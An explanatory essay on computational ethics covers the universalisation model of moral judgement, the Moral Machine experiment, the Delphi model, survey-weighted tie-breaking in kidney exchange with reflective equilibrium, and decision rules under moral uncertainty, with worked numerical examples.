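Many people think they ought to vote, although one vote almost never changes a national election and not voting is legal and common. If you ask why they don't stay at home, they'll often say, "What if everybody did that?" *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) turns this question into a formal model called universalisation.

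Levine and colleagues propose that people judge an act by imagining what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it, rather than if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but it isn't wrong to become one, because most people don't want to be dentists and nothing bad would follow from their feeling free to. On this account, the judgement depends on how many people would do the act if they thought it was allowed. Levine and colleagues call these people the interested parties and write their number as nᵢ.

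The model compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nobody does the act, and things go as well as U(0), where U measures how well off everyone is in total. In the other, all the interested parties do it, and things go as well as U(nᵢ). The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

If universal freedom would make things worse, U(0) is larger than U(nᵢ), so the exponent rises and the probability of approval falls. The number τ sets how strongly the difference between the worlds affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when there is no difference. A negative β means they lean towards approval.

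Most of the experiments use a story about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish sustainably. A new hook that catches far more fish comes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will. In the low-interest version, the other 19 don't want to use it. In the high-interest version, all 19 would like to but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

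John's fishing harms nobody in either version, yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the low-interest version and only 44 per cent in the high-interest one. Suppose that a collapse lowers utility by one unit and that the hook makes no other difference. With τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15, the formula's exponent is −1.15 when only John is interested, which gives a probability of 0.76. When all 20 are interested, the exponent is 1.39 − 1.15 = 0.24, which gives 0.44.

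The model has two adjustable numbers and can therefore fit any two percentages, so this match is not evidence for it. The evidence comes from comparing its predictions with those of rival models.

| Model | What a judgement depends on | Prediction when 19 others want the hook but won't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What one more user would change | Acceptable, since one hook does no harm |
| Pessimistic outcome | The same, assuming that everyone who wants the hook will use it | Acceptable, since the fish are doomed anyway |
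| Rule | Whether a rule forbids the act | Acceptable, since the lake has no such rule |
| Norm | How many people disapprove of the act | Less acceptable, if the others' restraint looks like disapproval |
| Universalisation | What would follow if everyone felt free to act | Less acceptable, since the fish would collapse |

Only the norm model makes the same prediction as universalisation here, so Levine and colleagues designed another study to separate the two. In this study, all the neighbours avoided the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and only whether heavy use would harm the fish varied. The norm model predicts the same judgement either way, but 93 per cent of participants approved of John using the hook when heavy use would not harm the fish, compared with 51 per cent when it would.

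Levine and colleagues also studied whose interests count. Some philosophers in the Kantian tradition condemn an act if it would defeat its own purpose once everybody did it. In the study's scenario, John runs a tour boat and has a new motor oil that raises his profits. If everyone on the lake used the oil, the fish would die, but John's business would be fine. Approval of his using the oil still fell, from 71 per cent when the fishermen had no interest in it to 42 per cent when they did. People seem to care about everyone who uses the lake, not just whether John's plan would undermine itself.

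In the most demanding test, participants judged John with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested, and the collapse came at either 7 or 13 hooks. Approval dropped fastest around each threshold, and a single pair of values for τ and β fitted both curves well. The fit improved when Levine and colleagues replaced their idealised utilities with ratings from a separate group of people. The idealised utilities were flat below the threshold, whereas this group generally expected a few hooks to make things slightly better, with the benefit shrinking as more people used them. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, fell from 621 to 609. This is a clear improvement, but it compares two versions of universalisation and does not test universalisation against a rival.

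Levine and colleagues obtained this close fit using only the 27 per cent of participants whose answers varied. Another 55 per cent approved of John's act however many people were interested, and 18 per cent always disapproved. They had also excluded half of the 700 people they recruited, because those people failed control questions. Excluding them was reasonable, since anyone who thinks the neighbours will copy John has an ordinary reason to object, but it makes the 27 per cent a poor estimate for the general public. Levine and colleagues claim only that universalisation is one mechanism among several, and they chose problems that would reveal it.

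More people recognise universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same, than apply it unprompted. When participants read about violations such as taking more fish than is sustainable, they accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation in 77 per cent of responses, against 20 per cent for "that harmed someone". Children aged 4 to 11 also showed signs of universalisation. They were more willing to let a boy take a stone from a path when no other child wanted one. But of the children who judged two such stories, one with low interest and one with high, 79 per cent gave the same answer to both.

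The model's great advantage is that it can handle a technology nobody has made a rule about, because its only inputs are the number of interested parties and the consequences. Someone still has to supply both inputs and choose which principle to universalise. Letting anyone use the hook would empty the lake, but letting anyone named John use it would probably be harmless, and Levine and colleagues leave open how people identify the right principle. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related research, groups universalisation with virtual bargaining (imagining what people would agree to if they could negotiate) as ways of working out what everyone could accept.

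### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad, first author of the 2022 paper that defined computational ethics, had earlier led *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). The study used people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of a case, without making assumptions about how they reason. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should kill. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

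Each session had 13 dilemmas, two each about species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, and one that was completely random. In an age dilemma, one group might be two girls and a man, and the other two women and an elderly man. The program then decided at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether any pedestrians were crossing legally. This allowed about 26 million different dilemmas.

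The random assignment lets the researchers isolate the effect of each feature. For age, they took the share of younger groups that visitors spared and subtracted the share of older groups. Younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be in the car's path or to be jaywalking, so those differences cancel out on average. The result, called an average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two shares add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, or roughly 53 per cent against 47.

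These figures depend partly on how the dilemmas were designed. Age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. In their supplement, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain that adding an equal number of dilemmas between similar groups would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and would increase those of staying on course, being a passenger and crossing legally. So "age counts eight times as much as swerving" would describe this set of dilemmas, not morality in general or even the people who took part.

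The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Weaker ones favoured people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians over passengers. Almost half a million visitors also reported their age, education, income, gender, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

Country made more difference. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

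- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters are based on standardised scores, so a low score means a preference is weaker than in other countries, not that people there prefer the opposite. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less tolerant of jaywalkers. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors had a stronger preference for high-status characters.

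Using the effects to predict verdicts on new dilemmas is risky. Each effect is an average over all the other features, so adding them up assumes, for instance, that age matters as much for a jaywalker as for a passenger. The effects also cannot account for features the experiment left out, such as whether the car's owner had ignored a warning about the brakes. If the owner had, many people would probably think that the passengers should bear the risk.

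The sample is another problem, because visitors chose to take part. In the accepted manuscript, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They think their sample resembles the tech-savvy people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, which makes it more useful for predicting sales than for setting public policy.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that forcing people to choose whom a self-driving car should save created some of the preferences they reported, because they could not ask the car to ignore a feature such as sex. They put these choices to about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally,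 97.9 per cent did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 per cent of respondents still wanted the car to ignore gender.

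The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the slider results agreed with visitors' earlier choices. Visitors still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, and the most common position for gender and fitness was the midpoint. Social status was the exception. Visitors had tended to save executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they wanted to treat them equally. The sliders started at positions estimated from each person's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers. Even so, the preference for the young looks real, though its strength depends heavily on how researchers ask. Bigman and Gray are right about gender and status, and a carmaker that programmed those preferences from the original results would be acting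 against what people say they want.

A broader criticism is that choices between certain deaths reveal little about driving. When a car overtakes a cyclist, leaving an extra half-metre shifts a little risk from the cyclist to people in oncoming traffic. Nobody's death is certain, and the car may have no information about anyone's age. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that dividing up risk is the more common problem and that certainty about outcomes is technologically unrealistic, but reply that society needs to agree on rules for dilemmas however rare they are. Even if it does, that doesn't make the results applicable to overtaking. Someone who would save one child over one pensioner in a certain crash might reject any scheme that exposes pensioners to more risk on every journey.

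### Delphi

The Moral Machine could measure only the features its designers had chosen. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, accepted any action a visitor typed and returned a short verdict such as "It's okay". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who describe the project in the journal article *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their dataset of about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Nobody wrote rules or listed the features that matter, so the network had to learn from the examples which words change a verdict.

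The AI system Delphi often matched human moral judgements. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes how Delphi classed ignoring a phone call from your boss as bad, including during workdays, but as justifiable if you were in a meeting. A hand-written program would need a separate exception for meetings and for thousands of other circumstances.

Delphi's failures were just as striking. It had trouble judging unlawful acts such as running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry does not. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* notes that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi did not judge it wrong for a parent to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for their children, and its verdict changed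 to "wasteful" only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website could also get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts fairly easily. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking questions.

These failures are compatible with 90 per cent agreement. A network does best on cases that resemble its training examples, and a test drawn from the same collection consists of such cases. Visitors to the website, however, were looking for strange cases. Researchers had probably collected few judgements of $15 million worth of Christmas presents, and the network had no account of what makes spending wasteful that it could apply instead. Universalisation has the opposite strengths, because it extends easily to new cases such as a new fishing hook but can't process a written description of them.

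Critics in natural language processing rejected the task of computing moral verdicts from text, using Delphi as their main example. Delphi's training data recorded what particular people thought about short descriptions, but its website presented the output as a verdict, without indicating who held that view or who was accountable for it. The critics wanted machine ethics to focus on current and near-future uses of language technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

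The 2025 article more modestly presents Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledges its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. This answers part of the criticism, because a forecast of American opinion can be accurate even where that opinion is mistaken. But how such a system is used matters more than how it is described. If a company built one into a chatbot to block whatever most Americans would condemn, its forecasts would work as moral rules for users in every country.

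### From "people judge it wrong" to "it is wrong"

Using a prediction as a moral rule involves an argument with a hidden step:

1. Most people judge that X is wrong.
2. Whatever most people judge to be wrong is wrong.
3. So X is wrong.

Better data can help a model predict people's moral judgements, but it cannot show that those judgements are right. A model trained on opinion in a slave-owning society might predict very accurately that people there found slavery acceptable, but slavery would still have been wrong. Delphi's developers and the Moral Machine team also sampled different populations, and predicting their judgements cannot show which population, if either, a machine should follow.

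Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the two tasks formally. The value problem is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a moral question q. The norm problem is to produce a judgement and a justification r that validly derives it from the principles of a moral theory T, applied to the relevant features of the case. A system can succeed at one task and fail at the other. A network could match the population's judgements perfectly without a valid justification for any of them. A simple utilitarian program could validly derive that John may use his hook, since nobody suffers, even though 56 per cent of the participants in the high-interest version disagreed.

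A valid derivation isn't enough either, because the theory might be false. Many philosophers think moral judgements are the best evidence available for choosing between theories. If a theory implied that torturing someone for fun was fine, almost everyone would reject the theory rather than change their mind about torture. On this view, moral judgements are roughly to ethics what observations are to science. Any of them can be mistaken, but a theory that conflicts with many of the most secure ones is doubtful.

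The usual reply appeals to *considered* judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and informed, have no personal stake, and still stand by their answer after reflection. Quick choices about 13 crash scenarios on the Moral Machine website hardly meet that standard. People may also answer the same question differently on another day, as studies of kidney allocation have found. Moral Machine visitors' quick choices favoured executives over homeless people, but visitors rejected that preference when asked about it directly. Their stated view is arguably better evidence about morality, though their quick choices predict what they would click next time.

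How much evidence a moral judgement provides depends on what causes it. Suppose that 80 per cent of careful judges would condemn an act if it were wrong, and 20 per cent would condemn it if it were not. One judge's condemnation then multiplies the odds that the act was wrong by four. But if the judges condemn it only because they dislike the person who did it, they would do so whether or not it was wrong, so their verdict provides no evidence that it was. Averaging the judgements of 40 million people removes nearly all the random error, but does not remove any bias they share.

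A model of the mechanism can be more useful for ethics than a more accurate network. People may object to John's hook because the lake would be empty if everyone felt free to use one, and philosophers can examine that reason. Many would find it a good one, but an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its actual consequences, would call it a mistake because John knows that nobody will copy him. The experiments can't settle that dispute, and the participants were divided.

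Predicting people's moral opinions is also useful in practice, whether or not those opinions are right. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that an ethical policy for self-driving cars will achieve little if the public refuses to ride in them, so a regulator has reason to know what people will tolerate. Some would go further and give public preferences authority over public decisions, arguing on democratic grounds that people should have a say in the rules they live under. Proposals to have machines hold a vote over preferences learned from individuals rest on this argument. Giving preferences this authority needs its own moral justification, based on fairness and consent, and the majority could still be wrong.

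## Bringing principles and judgements into agreement: kidney allocation

A moral principle can lead to an absurd judgement in a case its author never considered, and a survey of people's judgements can record a bias that most of them share. Moral philosophers have long tried to use principles and judgements to correct each other, a method the American philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You take the principles you accept and the judgements about particular cases that you feel sure of, look for conflicts between them, and revise whichever you have less reason to keep. You reach equilibrium when no conflicts remain, although a new case may start the process again.

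Suppose you believe that a hospital should give a kidney to whichever patient would gain the most years of life. One patient would gain 21 years and joined the waiting list last month. Another would gain 20 years and has waited six years. If you feel sure that the kidney should go to the patient who has waited longer, you have to revise your principle to account for waiting time. But if that patient would gain only two years, you might decide that sympathy had misled you, and keep the principle.

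### The computational version

Awad and colleagues want research teams to do the same thing with programs and data. Their computational reflective equilibrium works roughly like this:

1. **Formalise** the principles as logic, formulas or code, so that every case gets a definite verdict.
2. **Measure** intuitions about particular cases in representative samples of experts and the public.
3. **Compare** the two on test cases, which can be toy examples, extreme cases, real cases or simulations.
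4. **Revise** the principle or give up the intuition wherever they conflict, after researchers have discussed it together.
5. **Repeat** with new cases.

The comparison needs a metric, and choosing one is partly a moral decision. A program that agrees with people in 95 per cent of cases scores well on accuracy, but very badly on a measure of bias if the other 5 per cent all involve disabled patients. The procedure also doesn't specify whether to revise the principle or the intuition, so people have to decide that too.

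Awad and colleagues give several reasons why one round is not enough. Fixing one inconsistency can create another elsewhere. There are too many possible inputs to check them all. People and AI systems also keep learning, so a program that once matched people's judgements may stop doing so.

### How a kidney exchange works

Awad and colleagues illustrate their method with kidney exchange. Many patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is not a compatible donor, often because of blood type. A type A kidney suits only patients of type A or AB, and a type B kidney only those of type B or AB. Type O kidneys suit patients of any blood type, and type AB patients can take a kidney of any type. Two incompatible pairs can sometimes swap donors so that both patients receive a compatible kidney.

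An exchange collects these pairs and looks for loops, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a loop at once, so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Because the surgeries are simultaneous, exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs. Donors with no patient of their own can also start a chain. Once loops of three are allowed, finding the best set of loops is intractable in general, but optimisation software can handle real pools.

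The obvious aim is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but several solutions may tie. Imagine three patients:

- Ana has blood type A, and her donor has type B.
- Ben has type B, and his donor has type A.
- Carla also has type B, and her donor also has type A.

Ana can swap with Ben or with Carla. Ben and Carla can't swap with each other, because neither can take a kidney from a type A donor. Either swap gives two transplants, so an optimiser that only counts transplants scores them equally. Incidental details of the software then determine whether Ben or Carla gets a kidney.

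A designer could break the tie by using weights learned from people's choices, much as the Moral Machine measured preferences about crash victims. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, gives each patient a score p and predicts how often people will choose one patient over another. If a survey gives patients like Ben a score of 1.0 and patients like Carla 0.4, the prediction is:

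P(Ben over Carla) = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.4) = 0.71

So the program breaks the tie in Ben's favour. It does this every time such a tie occurs, even though about 29 per cent of people would have chosen Carla. A lottery based on the same survey would give her a 29 per cent chance of getting the kidney instead of none.

The scores don't measure how much a life is worth either. If almost everybody thought Ben had a slightly better claim, the model would give Carla a score near zero, because it uses how many people prefer Ben and not how strongly.

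### Learning the weights from the public

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues built a tie-breaker of this kind in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 responses for and 10 against. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, was second (53 to 5), and general health unrelated to kidney disease was third (44 to 9). Having dependents was far behind (18 to 5), so the researchers kept only the top three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

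Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each attribute had two possible values, which made eight profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28. These are the scores that best fitted the 8,092 choices:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
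| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike. Then, among the solutions that achieve this number, it picks the one with the highest total score. A low-scoring patient can therefore lose a kidney to a high-scoring one, but the algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to favour someone. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because they had not asked survey respondents whether, say, two patients from the top of the table should come before three from further down.

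They tested the tie-breaker in 20 simulations of five years each. About 61.7 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not it was used. Without the tie-breaker, the rate was about the same for every profile, but with it, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. It raised the match rate for the three highest-scoring profiles and lowered it for the three lowest-scoring.

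Nearly all of this difference came from pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Other pairs found matches at similarly high rates under both algorithms. So the tie-breaker would only slightly reduce a 70-year-old heavy drinker's chance of a match if his blood type made him easy to match, but would reduce it a lot if his blood type made him hard to match.

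When Freedman and colleagues kept the order of the scores but replaced their values with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993, the results barely changed. Ben is chosen over Carla whether her score is 0.4 or 0.999. The exact numbers matter only when a tie involves several patients at once, such as a choice between a pair with one high and one low score and a pair with two middling scores.

Freedman and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and did not want any exchange to adopt their weights. They thought doctors, patients, donors and policymakers would need to take part, and a real system would need to consider more than two ages. In the exchanges operating when they wrote, committees usually set the weights, often in an ad hoc way that outsiders could not easily follow. The US-wide exchange's policy considered, among other things, which hospital had registered a pair and whether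 the patient had ever donated an organ. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, describe an American system in which people at the national transplant network still design the allocation rules and software helps with the matching.

The weights that committees set also involve moral judgements. For example, giving priority to previous donors rewards past generosity. A survey makes such judgements easier to inspect, but not necessarily better.

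### A weight on health, and who pays for it

Most of Freedman's participants who mentioned general health thought it should count. Awad and colleagues imagine a kidney exchange that adopts a rule favouring healthier patients and then tests it. The rule could discriminate against poorer patients even though it doesn't use income, because their economic disadvantage makes them likely to have more additional illnesses.

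To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 40 per cent of poorer patients and 20 per cent of richer ones have a second serious illness. The program breaks ties in favour of the healthier patient, or at random if both are equally healthy. When a poorer patient ties with a richer one, the poorer one is healthier 12 per cent of the time and sicker 32 per cent of the time. The other 56 per cent of these ties are settled at random, and the poorer patient wins half of them. Overall, poorer patients win 40 per cent of the ties and richer ones win 60 per cent.

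The health rule now conflicts with the widely shared judgement that poverty shouldn't reduce anyone's chance of a kidney. The designers could drop health altogether, but then the program would ignore illnesses that make a transplant much less useful. A narrower rule would count an illness only if it reduces the benefit the patient can expect from the kidney. Severe heart disease would still count, but skin cancer in remission might not. Poorer patients would probably still lose slightly more ties, so the designers would have to run the test again and decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable.

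The test might also change people's intuitions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and one advised caution about penalising obesity when it is related to a patient's social and economic circumstances. Others objected to using criminal records because society's biases could carry over into the allocation. People who answer a quick survey may not think of these problems until someone shows them the consequences.

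### Asking the same people again

Computational reflective equilibrium needs a reliable measure of people's intuitions, but most surveys include each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

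In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions for analysis. On three easy choices, where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time. On three controversial ones, they did so only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The lowest possible figure is 50 per cent, because a person's usual answer is whichever they gave more often. Only five people never changed their answer on any of the six choices.

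People seem to change their answers because the decision is close, not because they rush. On the controversial choices, they took longer when they gave their less usual answer, with an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair of patients. They were also less consistent when a model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores. Someone with no preference between two patients may pick a different one each time, even if their values are stable.

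A tie-breaker like Freedman's relies almost entirely on the order of the scores, so small differences between them matter a great deal. If two profiles have nearly equal scores, repeating the survey could reverse their order. The program would then favour patients with the other profile in every tie between the two, although hardly anyone's opinion had changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible choices, while models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from training on a limited number of choices, since even models trained on choices generated by a fixed rule agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. The small gap between the first two figures therefore does not show that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers.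 People's judgements probably did shift between sessions, but by less than the 79.6 per cent figure suggests.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability. The 404 people it analysed completed three to five sessions each and, on average, changed their answers to repeated choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's other choices. One standard method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that a person picks almost at random.

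Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. In reflective equilibrium, judgements are supposed to change through reflection but not through fatigue. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened from a record of choices alone. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well, and suggest that some participants could be shown where their answers conflict. A participant who then decided which answer to keep would be practising reflective equilibrium on a small scale. Kierans and colleagues point out that changing judgements also cause trouble for AI benchmarks that use human answers as the standard.

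### Whether simple models capture people's reasons

Many models of moral preferences are linear. They multiply each feature of a patient by a weight and add the results, so a second child adds as much as the first. The interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people often reason differently. Half the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether there were one or two. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young.

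A linear model can only approximate such rules. Suppose someone assigns two points for having children, regardless of how many. The values for zero, one and two children are 0, 2 and 2. The best-fitting straight line rises by one point per child, which is too little for the first child and too much for the second.

Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating a separate score for each complete profile. That is practical with three yes-or-no attributes, but eight would produce 256 profiles and 32,640 pairs of profiles.

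How much this matters depends on the purpose of the model. Boerstler and colleagues added the patients' actual features to a linear model that used only the differences between them, and the fit did not improve. A simple model may therefore predict choices well enough while misrepresenting the reasons for them. The reasons are important for reflective equilibrium because they determine how people should revise a judgement when they learn new facts. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because he might not look after the new kidney. Others did so because they thought a patient who had ignored warnings was responsible for his illness. Both groups might give drinking the same weight, but evidence that former drinkers look after their kidneys well should change only the first group's minds.

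Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their views. One had said that a patient's expected working hours should be irrelevant, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Interviews are slow, and 20 people can't represent a country, but interviews reveal the kind of revision that reflective equilibrium requires and that a survey of choices doesn't record.

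### Whether agreement makes a rule right

Principles and judgements might match perfectly and still be prejudiced. If the public despised heavy drinkers and a committee wrote the principle "patients who caused their own illness come last", the program would match the survey closely and nobody would see a reason to revise it. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs coherent achieves little unless some of them were credible to begin with, since fiction can be coherent too.

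Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that principles and verdicts should fit the relevant facts and general theories about, for example, responsibility and fairness, as well as each other. Philosophers call this wide reflective equilibrium. If addiction turned out to be largely outside a drinker's control, the committee's principle would be harder to defend. Awad and colleagues likewise require agreement with scientific knowledge. They also discuss programming a system with what the public would believe without ignorance, inattention or bias, and suggest telling people how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves before asking them to choose.

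Researchers can also leave out features that most people consider morally irrelevant, as Freedman and colleagues did with race. They acknowledged that subtler biases could remain, and the health rule shows how. Idealising people's judgements has a similar limit, because someone must decide which influences count as bias, and that decision may itself be prejudiced.

Defenders can add that every alternative also starts from some moral judgement. A utilitarian who distrusts all intuitions about cases still relies on the judgement that suffering is bad. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a method with no starting assumptions, but a weaker defence of the computational version, where researchers may treat the average of thousands of quick answers as a considered judgement. The method can expose a prejudice only if someone tests that prejudice against a conflicting case or fact.

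The result also depends on whose intuitions researchers measure. Freedman's participants were online workers, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently from people with nothing at stake. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different allocation policies. Awad and colleagues ask for representative samples of both experts and the public, but such samples don't settle how much weight each group's views should get.

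Researchers can partly address this by asking each group the questions it is best placed to answer. Doctors know more than the public about whether a transplant will succeed, but as Freedman and colleagues observe, medical training doesn't seem to help much in judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Researchers can also report each group's results separately. It doesn't matter which group the program follows if they agree, but if they disagree, more data won't resolve the dispute, and the exchange needs a fair way to decide between them.

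This process can lead to more than one result. Two committees could start with the same survey and find the same disadvantage for poorer patients. One might drop health from the rule, while the other might count only illnesses that reduce the benefit of a transplant. Each could then adjust its other principles until they agreed with its judgements, and the two committees would give the same kidney to different people.

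A common reply is that scientists face the same problem when two theories fit all the evidence, and they look for more evidence that favours one. That works less well in ethics if the committees disagree about which judgements count as evidence. A more modest reply is that both rules may be morally permissible. The exchange would then need a legitimate way to choose one, and should apply the chosen rule consistently. This is plausible when both rules save as many people as possible. It is harder to accept if one rule allows fewer transplants to favour certain patients, because someone then goes without a kidney that the other rule would have provided.

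## Choosing an action when theories or people disagree

Two committees can both apply reflective equilibrium carefully and still disagree about who should get a kidney, and a program has to act in the meantime. Sometimes a single designer is unsure which of two moral theories is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. In other cases, people disagree even though each is fairly sure of their own view.

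Choosing between conflicting moral theories and choosing between people's conflicting views involve similar mathematics but have different aims. A designer who is unsure which theory is right wants to avoid acting wrongly, and has no duty to give weight to a theory that turns out to be false. When people disagree, even those who are mistaken have some claim to influence the rules they live under.

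### Following one theory or weighing them all

Suppose a hospital is building a triage program. It can train the program on patients' records without asking permission (option x), or ask first and lose the records of those who refuse (option y). The designer has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory and 0.4 in a theory of rights. Each theory assigns each option a choiceworthiness score, which measures the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it.

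| Option | Utilitarian theory (0.6) | Rights theory (0.4) | Expected score | Expected score with the rights scores divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: don't ask | 10 | −50 | −14 | 5.6 |
| y: ask first | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 4.84 |

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares several rules for such cases. One, called My Favorite Theory, is to choose the option that ranks highest under the most probable theory, which here is x. Another is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each score by the credence in its theory and adding up the results for each option. Option x gets 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 and y gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, so under this rule the designer would choose y.

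My Favorite Theory is simple, but the action it selects can depend on how the designer counts theories. Suppose the designer realises that the utilitarian theory has two versions, both favouring x, and assigns each a probability of 0.3. The rights theory is now the most probable single theory, so the rule switches to y, even though the designer's confidence that x is right has not changed.

Choosing the option most likely to be right would fix that, but it would still ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor, Susan, who is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. They think she should choose a third option, which is slightly wrong on both views.

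Oddly, Susan is then certain that she is doing something at least slightly wrong. But with either alternative, she would have an even chance of doing something terrible.

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Suppose Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

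One drawback of maximising expected choiceworthiness is that an improbable theory can dominate the decision if the stakes are enormous under that theory. If the designer had a credence of only 0.01 in a theory on which x scored −10,000, that theory alone would lower x's expected choiceworthiness by 100 points.

### Putting theories on one scale

The last column of the table shows a more basic problem. Dividing the rights theory's scores by 50 reverses the decision, even though the new scores express the same theory. They rank the options in the same order and keep the relative sizes of the gaps between them, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Neither theory determines how many utilitarian points a privacy violation is worth.

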